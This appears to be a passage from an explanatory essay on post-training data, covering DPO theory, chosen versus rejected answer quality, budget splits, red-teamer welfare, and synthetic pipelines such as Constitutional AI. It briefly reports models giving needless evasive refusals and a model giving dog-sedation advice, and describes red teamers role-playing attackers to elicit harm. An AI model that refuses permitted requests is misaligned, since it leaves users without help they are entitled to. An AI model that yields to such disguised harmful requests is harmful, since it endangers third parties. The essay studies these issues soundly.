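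This limit is looser in real training, for two reasons. Developers usually set $\beta$ near 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power, so a reply twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling. The trained model may then favour the best of the chosen answers much more strongly than the dataset does. The proof also assumes that each reply's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a real network all replies depend on the same parameters. That is how the model in Geng and colleagues' experiment could train on examples with three headings and then write answers with 81.

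Pan and colleagues also study the case where the chosen answers stay fixed and the rejected ones are sampled fresh from the model during training. When $\beta$ is small, each DPO step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with roughly equal force. But the downward pushes fall on replies in proportion to how often the model gives them, and because probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel out on average. That leaves the upward push on the chosen answers and a weak pull towards the original model, which together amount to SFT. In this setting, the model learns almost nothing from the bad examples, though they cost almost nothing to produce.

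### Testing each half of the pair

Pan and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone SFT. They gathered five answers to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a reward model to rank them from best to worst. They then trained on different combinations of these answers and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, correcting for length. Each figure is an average of three runs.

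| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 12.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen answers from low to best quality added 10.7 points. Making the rejected answers worse, from high to worst quality, added only 2.9, even though the reward model's scores changed more.

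Improving the chosen answers also widens the gap between them and the rejected ones, which could by itself explain the improvement. Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the two effects. When they kept the gap roughly constant, improving the chosen answers raised the win rate by 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another. When they kept the chosen answers the same, more than tripling the gap added 0.8 points, and nearly doubling it in a different dataset added 1.4. They also replaced a tenth of the pairs with ones that included the model's own output. This raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

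The link also held with SFT. Plain SFT on the chosen answers reached 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for DPO using the same chosen answers and fresh rejected ones.

Good chosen answers mostly improve conversational quality, as rated by an automated judge. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, moving from low to best chosen answers raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.4%. A reward model selected the "best" answers, and it may favour some of the same qualities as the judge.

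### Good enough may be good enough

Geng and colleagues disagree with Pan and colleagues about how good the chosen answers have to be. Geng's team started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and took all the chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. Training on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the Tülu 3 pairs, which came from much stronger models, raised it to 63.0.

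They then tried all 21 pairings of seven models from one family. Results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, after which a wider gap made no difference. They agree with Pan and colleagues that making rejected answers worse soon stops helping. But they found that chosen answers needed to be only about as good as the model's own, and that improving them further brought little. The two findings may be compatible if the poorer tiers in Pan and colleagues' experiment were worse than what the model could already produce.

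Rejected answers can also be too good. When Geng and colleagues trained a smaller model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models from the same family, the smaller model got worse. They suspect that it was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

Developers have followed both approaches. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta paid for better chosen answers by having annotators edit the preferred ones. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on pairs that contrast answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, on the theory that the gap matters more than the quality of either answer. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pairing the best and worst of four sampled answers, but for safety prompts the best one also had to reach a minimum score. That exception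 is sensible because the best answer sampled may still be dangerous, and a model shouldn't be taught to prefer it.

### Splitting a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how a developer should divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparison pairs. They did more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both without any post-training. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget. They trained the models on the demonstrations with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO.

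Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best mix had a growing share of comparison pairs, often three for every demonstration. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples that were one quarter demonstrations did as well as 20,000 that were three quarters demonstrations. The pattern was similar when KTO replaced DPO.

Using no demonstrations at all was a mistake, especially in maths. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. An untrained model tends to answer a maths question with a bare number, and DPO penalises it for moving far from its usual behaviour, so it has trouble learning to write out its reasoning. Allocating less than 10% of the budget to SFT before DPO improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

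One of their test questions shows what the demonstrations did. In the question, two pairs of heels together cost $5 less than a pair of boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104.

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | "$200", with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
| 10,000 pairs | Numbered steps that soon repeat one meaningless line |
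| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | Clear steps and $104 |

The demonstrations taught the model the format, and the pairs then improved its reasoning within that format. This is only one question, but the result is consistent with a manual check of 50 answers, where 10,000 pairs made the model more likely to reason in steps but didn't teach it the required format.

The experiment may also understate how much the pairs depended on demonstrations. To make the maths pairs, Raghavendra and colleagues sampled answers from a Llama model they had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, because they needed a model with some mathematical ability. Even the runs with no demonstrations in the budget therefore relied on those 1,000.

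### When one kind costs more than the other

These comparisons treated every example as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the price of demonstrations relative to pairs for the maths and instruction-following tasks. In their own maths data, which GPT-4o helped to produce, a demonstration had cost about twice as much as a pair. They also simulated demonstrations priced at ten times, five times, equal to and one fifth of the price of a pair.

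If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a pair, the money for 1,000 demonstrations buys 10,000 pairs, which strengthens the case for pairs. If a pair costs five times as much as a demonstration, the money for 1,000 pairs buys 5,000 demonstrations. At most of these prices, the best plan was still to start with some SFT and then spend more heavily on pairs. Relying mainly on SFT made sense only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than pairs. At larger budgets, favoring pairs was better even when prices were equal, so cost can't be the only reason to favor them.

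This result counts against doing without good examples, because a few hundred or a thousand demonstrations made a large difference. It also counts against buying tens of thousands of them, because spending the money elsewhere helped more. It doesn't show that bad examples work on their own, since each pair also contains a chosen answer. In maths, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

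It is less clear how far the result extends. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and each run trained a model for only one task. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) argues that the work establishes only a broad trend, and that a developer would still have to search for the best split and could not assume that the same split would suit a larger model. But a similar pattern has appeared in biology. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 examples about protein function between SFT and reinforcement learning. The model scored 0.95 out of 1 with 4,000 examples for SFT, 0.77 with none, and 0.28 with all 20,000.

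### What the model already knows

Those who favour bad examples can accept most of this evidence and reply, as Cheng does, that current models have already learned what good answers look like. The opening calculation assumed a model that gave equal probability to 1,000 replies, only one of which was right. A well-trained model might instead give 60% of its probability to a good reply and 40% to a single bad one. Ruling out the bad reply then leaves only the good one, so a flag supplies as much information as a demonstration, about 0.74 bits, and is the better purchase if it costs less.

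The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues used to explain the success of a few good examples, supports this reply equally well. Newer evidence for it comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which measures how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. Before adaptation, the models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of 90 words of plain text, brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2%. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that, with a fixed amount of computing time after pretraining, better pretraining means a larger share should go to reinforcement learning instead of SFT.

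However, flagging a bad answer helps only when the model's next most likely answer is good, and pretraining can't determine which answer a developer wants. The web has plenty of advice on sedating dogs, and plenty of people on it would refuse to help someone drug a neighbour's pet. If a developer flags the dosing advice that LIMA's model gave, the most likely remaining reply could be a refusal, a suggestion to call animal control or the name of a different sedative.

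## The case that the low price leaves out harm to workers

The usual price of a bad example covers the few minutes a red teamer spends asking a model for something harmful, such as advice on sedating a neighbour's dog, and reading the reply. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that this work can also damage people's mental health. They think AI companies risk repeating what happened at social media companies, where the distress of content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts, got little attention for years. If the work makes a red teamer sleep badly and the employer doesn't pay for treatment, the recorded price of the example is too low because it leaves out that harm.

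This argument applies only to bad examples that could distress workers. Marking "Paris" as a wrong answer for the capital of Germany doesn't harm anyone. The argument matters for safety training, where the outputs to avoid include hate speech, descriptions of abuse and instructions for violence.

### Playing the attacker

Unlike a content moderator, a red teamer helps make the material being judged. Gillespie and colleagues describe workers who take on a persona, such as a harasser or a sex trafficker, invent a plan that this person might follow, and judge the model's output. To get the reply about poisoning the dog, a tester has to work out how an angry neighbour would disguise the question, and succeeds only if the model answers.

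Gillespie and colleagues worry that this can cause moral injury, the distress people feel after doing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral code. They quote a red teamer's suggested motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Someone who is good at the job may start to doubt their own character.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues call this "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) and argue that taking part does a different kind of harm from watching. Their evidence comes mostly from other settings. American veterans who had killed people in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a character they knew to be unreal still showed physical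 signs of stress. These signs were weaker but still present when the character communicated only in text.

These comparisons make the harm plausible but don't show how common or severe it is among red teamers. Killing a person is very different from typing a request to a chatbot, and the result for text suggests that testing a language model may be easier to bear than testing an image generator.

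Pendse and colleagues look to other professions for ways to protect red teamers. Actors who play disturbing characters use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from the part, and a red teamer could do something similar by keeping a separate username or computer profile for attacks. Some conflict photographers treat disturbing images like radiation, tracking their dose and stopping when they notice their own warning signs. An employer would have to pay for the time both practices take.

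### What workers report

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. In the summer of 2023, the researchers surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs, learn how their writers talked and bring that language back to the team. Others described guilt and intrusive thoughts outside working hours. The study also found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

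The survey's averages are milder than the quotations. Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5 on average, between fair and good, and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Sleep tended to be worse among people who worked with harmful content for longer without a break, although the correlation can't show which caused which. Only nine of the 67 respondents did any red teaming, and they spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while about three-fifths of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours.

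Zhang and colleagues later showed 14 workers a list of 11 challenges in workshops. Psychological and physical symptoms were among the six that participants agreed with most strongly, but moral injury was among the three they agreed with least. Only one participant identified as an AI tester, so the low agreement may mean that moral injury is less of a problem for moderators and labellers than for people who play the attacker, but it doesn't establish that moral injury is common.

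Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-authored all three of these works, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work. Most of their companies provided no formal psychological support, and one interviewee said that staff were responsible for their own mental health. Red teams were often small and junior. One consisted of four part-time interns, and another had six junior testers facing 17 senior engineers who defended the system.

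One interviewee, a woman at an e-commerce company, said that her team had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. A male colleague had complained that the work affected his sex life, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. This would keep the price down by giving the work to people who are less able to refuse it. But the account comes mainly from her, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, so it is evidence about one workplace and not about the industry.

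### Outsourcing and missing support

Ren and colleagues also heard that companies had hired large outside teams to label harmful content because models were producing so much output. Gillespie and colleagues argue that outsourcing makes workers harder to trace and protect, especially when a company splits the work among people in many countries. One contractor in the *AURA* interviews said that the wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors".

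The United States has similar gaps. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, announced by the Alphabet Workers Union (2025), surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, 11% had paid "wellness time" and only 1% had a time limit on sensitive work. Employers had asked 70% to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most workers said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign.

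Payment rules can add to the pressure. One worker described adversarial tasks with a two-hour limit and no pay unless the model "broke". A tester who finds the conversation upsetting after 90 minutes has a financial reason to keep going. Such a rule lowers what the company pays per model failure because workers go unpaid for attempts that don't produce one.

A union and an advocacy group produced this survey to make a case for reform and recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The respondents also included search raters, moderators and writers, so the figures don't describe red teamers specifically. But they show that many workers in the trade lack the protections that researchers recommend.

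Even where support exists, it is hard to tell whether it works. All nine red teamers in the *AURA* survey had access to professional help, but only five used it. Gillespie and colleagues mention a public red-teaming event where no one used the on-call therapists, which the organisers took as a sign that the event was safe. But people may avoid therapists because of stigma, deadlines or fear for their jobs. Employers also have a reason not to investigate, since a record of distressed workers could increase their legal liability.

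### Forty-five minutes of red teaming

Most of this evidence comes from people's recollections of their work. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how people felt immediately before and after a red-teaming session. The 20 participants were South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that faces prejudice in hiring and dating. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce stereotypes about their own group.

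Participants' distress and negative feelings rose by about one standard deviation. They also became more conscious of the stigma and less confident about how others saw their group. Their individual self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly. Kim and colleagues recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants after reactions that included a pounding heart and shame.

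The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Success could make them feel both proud and hurt, and some found it comforting when the chatbot refused to insult them. But one participant who never succeeded felt ashamed of having tried to get a chatbot to agree that students like them were inferior. A developer who counts only usable examples would leave out that person's distress.

Many participants nonetheless valued the experience. Fourteen wanted more time, and some felt they were protecting others from biased systems. People may accept distress for a purpose they believe in, which makes it harder to see distress simply as a harm imposed on workers.

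The study had no comparison group and no later measurement to show how long the effects last. Its unusual conditions could also have made the effects larger or smaller. Attacking one's own group is probably more painful than most red teaming. But Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed possible signs of trauma, monitored everyone for distress and offered a guided meditation afterwards. Commercial red teamers may do the work for months without any of these safeguards.

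### The Kenyan labelling work for OpenAI

In the best-known case of harm, workers read text and did no role-play. In January 2023, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label passages describing child sexual abuse, torture and suicide for a filter that would detect such text. Sama's workers in Kenya did the labelling for less than $2 an hour. Four workers told *TIME* that the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed part of their account of the counselling. It had ended the work in February 2022, months earlier than planned. In July 2023, former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate.

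These labels served a different purpose from a red teamer's transcripts, and the work was closer to content moderation. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which more frequent exposure to distressing content went with more lasting distress. The Kenyan case suggests that text alone can be harmful if there is enough of it and it is bad enough. A worker can classify a description of torture in a minute and remember it for years, so the time needed to apply a label is a poor guide to the harm involved.

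The dispute has since widened from one contract to conditions across the industry. Kenyan labellers founded the Data Labellers Association, which campaigns for mental health support and better pay, according to WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025) quotes a Kenyan worker who spent whole days looking at crime scenes without any mental health support. Some data workers in Nairobi have turned to dangerous drugs to cope, according to FES's *Data Workers' Inquiry*. In February 2026, *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms*, from the German development agency GIZ, reported that suitable care remained extremely limited across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Confidentiality agreements still routinely kept workers from reporting harm, which also makes it hard for outsiders to estimate its extent.

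### Workers who enjoyed it

Ganguli and colleagues report that their red teamers had a much better experience, enjoying the task and having no significant negative emotions. Before starting, the researchers consulted people who had managed the safety of moderators at large technology companies. They then warned workers about the content, let them choose their own topics and encouraged them to take breaks.

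The published survey scores come from a different group, the people who read and rated the attacks afterwards. Fifteen of these reviewers returned 49 optional surveys, scoring ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). "Upset" averaged 0.31 and "ashamed" 0.24. The highest averages were 1.73 for "attentive" and 1.33 for "active", which suggests mild engagement more than delight, although some reviewers commented on how much fun the tasks were.

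The reviewers also had better protection than the attackers. They could preview a conversation and skip it, they shared a chat channel with the research staff, and the researchers paid them by the hour to avoid the stress of quotas. Most attackers received a fixed sum for each set of five conversations. The surveys went out irregularly through the chat channel, and anyone who found the work upsetting and left would have been unlikely to answer.

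How long people did the work matters too. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts, so if the 15 did all the reviewing, they averaged 200 transcripts each. The 50 or so most active attackers averaged about 620 attempts each. At the pace Ganguli and colleagues give, at least ten conversations an hour, that is at most about 60 hours each. Many people in the *AURA* survey spent that long on harmful content every two weeks, and most had been in their roles for at least two years.

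These results are good evidence that short, well-run red teaming need not upset people, but they provide little evidence about the effects of doing it as a career. Workers also can't always choose their own topics. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common subjects in a sample of the attacks, perhaps because people avoided them or didn't think of them. A developer who needs examples on those subjects may have to assign them to someone.

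### People who write good answers

Workers who write good examples may still encounter harmful material. Someone who writes a careful reply to a person planning suicide has to read the message and think about what might happen next. One prompt writer in the American survey felt forced to sign the waiver for sensitive content. A reviewer who approves a model's good answers may also have to read and reject the bad ones.

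Writing good answers probably exposes workers to less harmful material than eliciting bad ones in many cases. To write a refusal to the question about poisoning the dog, a worker has to read the question but doesn't need to see a recipe or invent a more persuasive way of asking. The worker also produces something helpful, which may protect against moral injury. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared the two groups of workers, so the size of any difference is unknown.

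### Adding protection to the price

A rough calculation shows how much safeguards could change the price of a bad example. It uses three figures from Ganguli and colleagues (pay of $20 an hour, ten conversations an hour, and a 35% success rate) and counts each successful conversation as one usable example.

The remaining figures are illustrative assumptions. An unprotected worker red teams for 40 hours a week. A protected worker red teams for 20 hours a week, gets a paid 15-minute break for each of those hours, and has one hour of counselling, for which the employer pays a $120 fee and the worker's wage. The protected worker spends the other 14 hours on ordinary tasks that the employer would have paid for anyway.

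| Each week | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for red teaming | $800 | $400 |
| Paid breaks | – | $100 |
| Counselling, including wages | – | $140 |
| Total cost | $800 | $640 |
| Usable examples | 140 | 70 |
| Cost per example | $5.71 | $9.14 |

The safeguards raise the price by 60%. If six workers share a counselling session, the price falls to $7.71. If the employer has no other work for them but still pays for the 14 hours, it rises to $13.14. The limit on exposure therefore costs a company little if it has varied work, but much more if it hires people only to attack models.

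Safeguards also add more to the cost of each example as models become harder to break. At a success rate of 5%, an example costs $40 without safeguards and $64 with them, a difference of $24 instead of $3.43. The worker spends the same hours thinking like an attacker but produces fewer examples.

These sums pay for attempts to prevent harm, but some harm may remain. Gillespie and colleagues call for research on which protective measures work, and without it nobody can say how much distress an hour of counselling prevents. A worker's lasting illness could cost far more than $240 a week in lost earnings and treatment, whoever pays.

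Safeguards don't necessarily make good examples a better buy. In this calculation they add $12 to each hour of exposure. If people who write good answers to harmful prompts need the same protection, their hourly cost also rises by 60%, and the ratio between the two prices doesn't change. The relative price gap narrows only to the extent that writing a good answer harms the worker less than provoking a bad one.

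## The case that machine-written data has removed the price gap

If models both write and judge the replies, a developer has no workers to pay or protect. One model writes two replies to the question about the neighbour's dog, and another picks the better one. The developer pays for the good and bad examples together, so it makes little sense to ask which was cheaper.

### One pair, one price

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, describe such a pipeline in enough detail to price each step. An 8-billion-parameter model writes a user's opening message in the voice of a randomly chosen persona, perhaps a nurse who works nights. It continues the conversation for up to three turns and writes two versions of the last reply, which differ only because sampling is random. Filters remove roughly half of the raw output, including near-duplicates and texts of unusual length.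 A larger model then compares the two replies 32 times, in shuffled order, and the majority vote decides which is chosen and which is rejected.

At commercial computing rates, a finished pair cost $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. Nearly all of that went to judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations, including the discarded ones, cost $15.56 in total, while judging them cost $1,052.67. Each helpfulness pair therefore cost about 0.015 cents to write and one cent to judge, and the judging covered both replies at once.

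Stricter pipelines discard more of the pairs they generate. The pipeline in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* keeps a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scores above 6 and beats the worst by at least 2 points. Discarding the other pairs raises the price of those that remain, but equally for the good and bad answers.

### Constitutional AI

The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels on harmful outputs, so they wrote 16 short principles for a model to apply. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

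In the first stage, they took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it harmful requests, which it often granted. For example, when a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful in its reply and rewrite it. The new version called the plan an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They repeated this four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten replies. The bad answer served as a first draft of the good one. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten replies were still generally less harmful.

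In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices trained a preference model, which guided reinforcement learning as in RLHF. Crowdworkers found the final model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the older models had learned to say "I can't answer that" because crowdworkers had rewarded such replies.

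Principles are also cheaper to change than labels. When overtrained, the new model became harsh, or told people who asked offensive questions that they were valued and cared for. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage these overreactions, and this seemed to help. A developer using human labels might have to collect the comparisons again.

People still did much of the work. Red teamers had written 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, so some workers had already been exposed to material that can cause distress. A model wrote the rest after seeing a few examples. People also labelled all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. Anthropic had automated judging harm but still paid people to judge helpfulness, which fits Cheng's view that prohibitions are easier to state than preferences.

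### Safety and preference data in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still divides the work this way, combining human comparisons of helpfulness with synthetic safety data. NVIDIA's safety pairs can teach a model when to help as well as when to refuse. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) pairs a safe chosen answer with an unsafe rejected one for harmful prompts, and an ordinary chosen answer with a needless refusal for harmless prompts. The model writes that refusal on instruction, so an example of over-refusal costs no more than any other short reply. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds an explicit policy for each prompt. Software infers what sort of response is appropriate, for instance when a user may be at risk of self-harm, and the model answers accordingly.

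Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used no new human annotation in *Rufus-Air*. Their team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model to imitate about 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, many of them written by other developers' models. After several rounds of reinforcement learning, the model beat the official release of the same base model on every benchmark they reported except one for creative writing. A team that can download good examples pays almost nothing for them, though somebody else paid to make them.

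Useful bad answers can become scarce when good ones are so plentiful. The Allen Institute for AI had this problem with the chat model in *Olmo 3* (2025). It replaced the models that wrote and judged answers for an older preference dataset with better ones, but the average benchmark score stayed flat, at 55.4 against 55.5. The researchers suspected that even the rejected answers were now too good to provide much contrast. Adding weaker models to the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4.

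They also tried a method from Geng and colleagues that needs no judge. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one, which gave an average of 57.6. Combining the two kinds of pairs gave 60.4. Geng's team had found that GPT-4o also preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, which gives some support for skipping the judge.

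*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) did the reverse for some of its reward model's training data. It took good answers from a weaker model and bad ones from a stronger model, which was given, for example, a slightly off-topic prompt. According to the paper, the reward model could otherwise tell the two apart too easily. In such a pair, the bad answer probably takes more computing to produce than the good one.

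### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on human and synthetic pairs to test whether the synthetic ones are worth their low price. They assumed a price of $1.30 for each human pair, based on Ganguli and colleagues' red-team collection, so they used the price of attacking a chatbot as the price of comparing helpful answers or summaries. The overall pattern was the same at assumed prices from $1.00 to $1.60.

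| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, first with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO on the pairs. A judge model compared each trained model's replies with reference answers to 2,048 test prompts.

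On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. Olmo's win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human data barely changed the models' helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, the best human dataset beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

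On summaries, training on human data never worked as well as training on synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 72% with synthetic pairs and 59% with $13,000 of human ones. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and a little human data made it worse. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human pairs and didn't recover until about 6,000, which would have cost $7,800. With 12,000 pairs, it was 53%, still well below the win rate from a few hundred dollars of synthetic data.

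No mixture of human and synthetic data that Banerjee and colleagues tried had a higher average win rate than the better of the two alone. They spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data, because synthetic pairs are so much cheaper that spending 90% on human helpfulness data still buys 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. Llama's summaries scored between 52% and 56% with mixed data, worse than with either kind alone.

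These results are strong evidence that a small budget goes further on synthetic pairs. They are weaker evidence about human writing, especially carefully written demonstrations, because in the best human helpfulness dataset people compared assistant replies rather than writing them. The experiment therefore mostly compares human judging with machine judging. The synthetic helpfulness data also had an advantage, since the generator saw a sample conversation from the dataset that supplied the test prompts, and filters matched the lengths of its output to that dataset. This advantage can't explain all the results, because the human summaries came from the same source as their test and still did worse than the synthetic ones.

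Using a model to judge the comparisons may also have biased the results. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task and agreed with the model about as often as with each other, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

### Does the generator set a ceiling?

Banerjee and colleagues think the synthetic curves flattened because a single 8-billion-parameter model wrote every example and a single judge labelled them. Each additional pair from the same source adds less new information. The curves might flatten at a higher level with a stronger generator, and theirs was far weaker than the best models of 2026.

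Contrasting good answers with worse ones can improve a model more than imitating the good ones. When the Olmo team trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate more answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, its performance fell. When they used DPO to contrast the larger model's answers with much worse ones, the average score rose from 70.1 to 72.7. But this doesn't always work. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested pairs with chosen answers from a model of 4 or 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. In its experiments with small models, average scores changed by −1.0 to +1.6 points.

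Neither method can add information that is missing from every answer. Suppose a town has a mediation service for disputes about barking dogs, and the generator's training didn't cover it. A judge can pick the best of four replies or four hundred, but none will mention the service. A person who knows about the service could write a good answer that mentions it.

The same problem affects skills. In Constitutional AI, the model had to be able to follow instructions, which it had learned from human comparisons, before it could criticise itself. Raghavendra and colleagues likewise had to train their generator on 1,000 demonstrations before it could write usable maths pairs. A low price per pair can therefore leave out earlier human work that made the generator useful.

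### When the generator and the judge share a fault

Repeated voting removes a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. In Banerjee and colleagues' work, the judge's individual verdicts on helpfulness matched its majority verdict 91.9% of the time. This shows that the labels are stable, but they could still be wrong.

The Olmo researchers found that their judge preferred longer answers and that larger models wrote longer ones, so picking winners by either the judge or model size would teach the new model to ramble. In the chat data, they limited the difference in length between winning and losing answers to 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores, particularly in maths, but the shorter answers almost always did better in their own informal tests. People had to notice the problem and decide that brevity mattered more than the benchmark scores.

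In safety training, the danger comes from pairs whose answers differ too much in style. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on several kinds of pairs and counted how often adversarial prompts led to a fully harmful reply. The safest models were trained on pairs of their own answers, ranked by a reward model. The least safe were trained on pairs in which their own answers were rejected and the chosen ones came from people, GPT-4o or larger models. When the chosen answers came from GPT-4o, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, which suggests that the model was learning to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of what made a reply safe.

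This result supports the case for a single price more than any saving does, because the cheapest pairs were also the best. Similarly, the Bilibili team's chat model did worse with human-written refusals than with its own. But all six models behind the first result had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so they could write safe replies. A model that never writes safe replies would give the judge only harmful ones to choose from.

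The rule may not extend to pairs in which both answers come from other models. Olmo's chat models learned mostly from such pairs. During preference training, the 32-billion-parameter version's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, while the smaller version's rose from 89.5 to 89.9.

### From answers to principles and rubrics

Human writing has moved towards the standards that models use to judge answers. Many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, score an answer $y$ as

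$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, v(c_k, y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $v(c_k, y)$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $c_k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_k$ is 5 for a critical criterion, 3 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. A rubric for the barking dog might work like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Talk to the neighbour and keep a log | Buy earplugs | Bang on the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests no harm to the dog or harassment of the neighbour | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
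| Suggests talking to the neighbour | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the local council | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0 |

A grader can use the same three criteria to tell good answers from bad ones and to grade any number of further replies to the prompt, so they only have to be written once for both kinds of example. But to write the second and third criteria, the writer has to know what a good answer contains, and working that out is much of the work of writing one.

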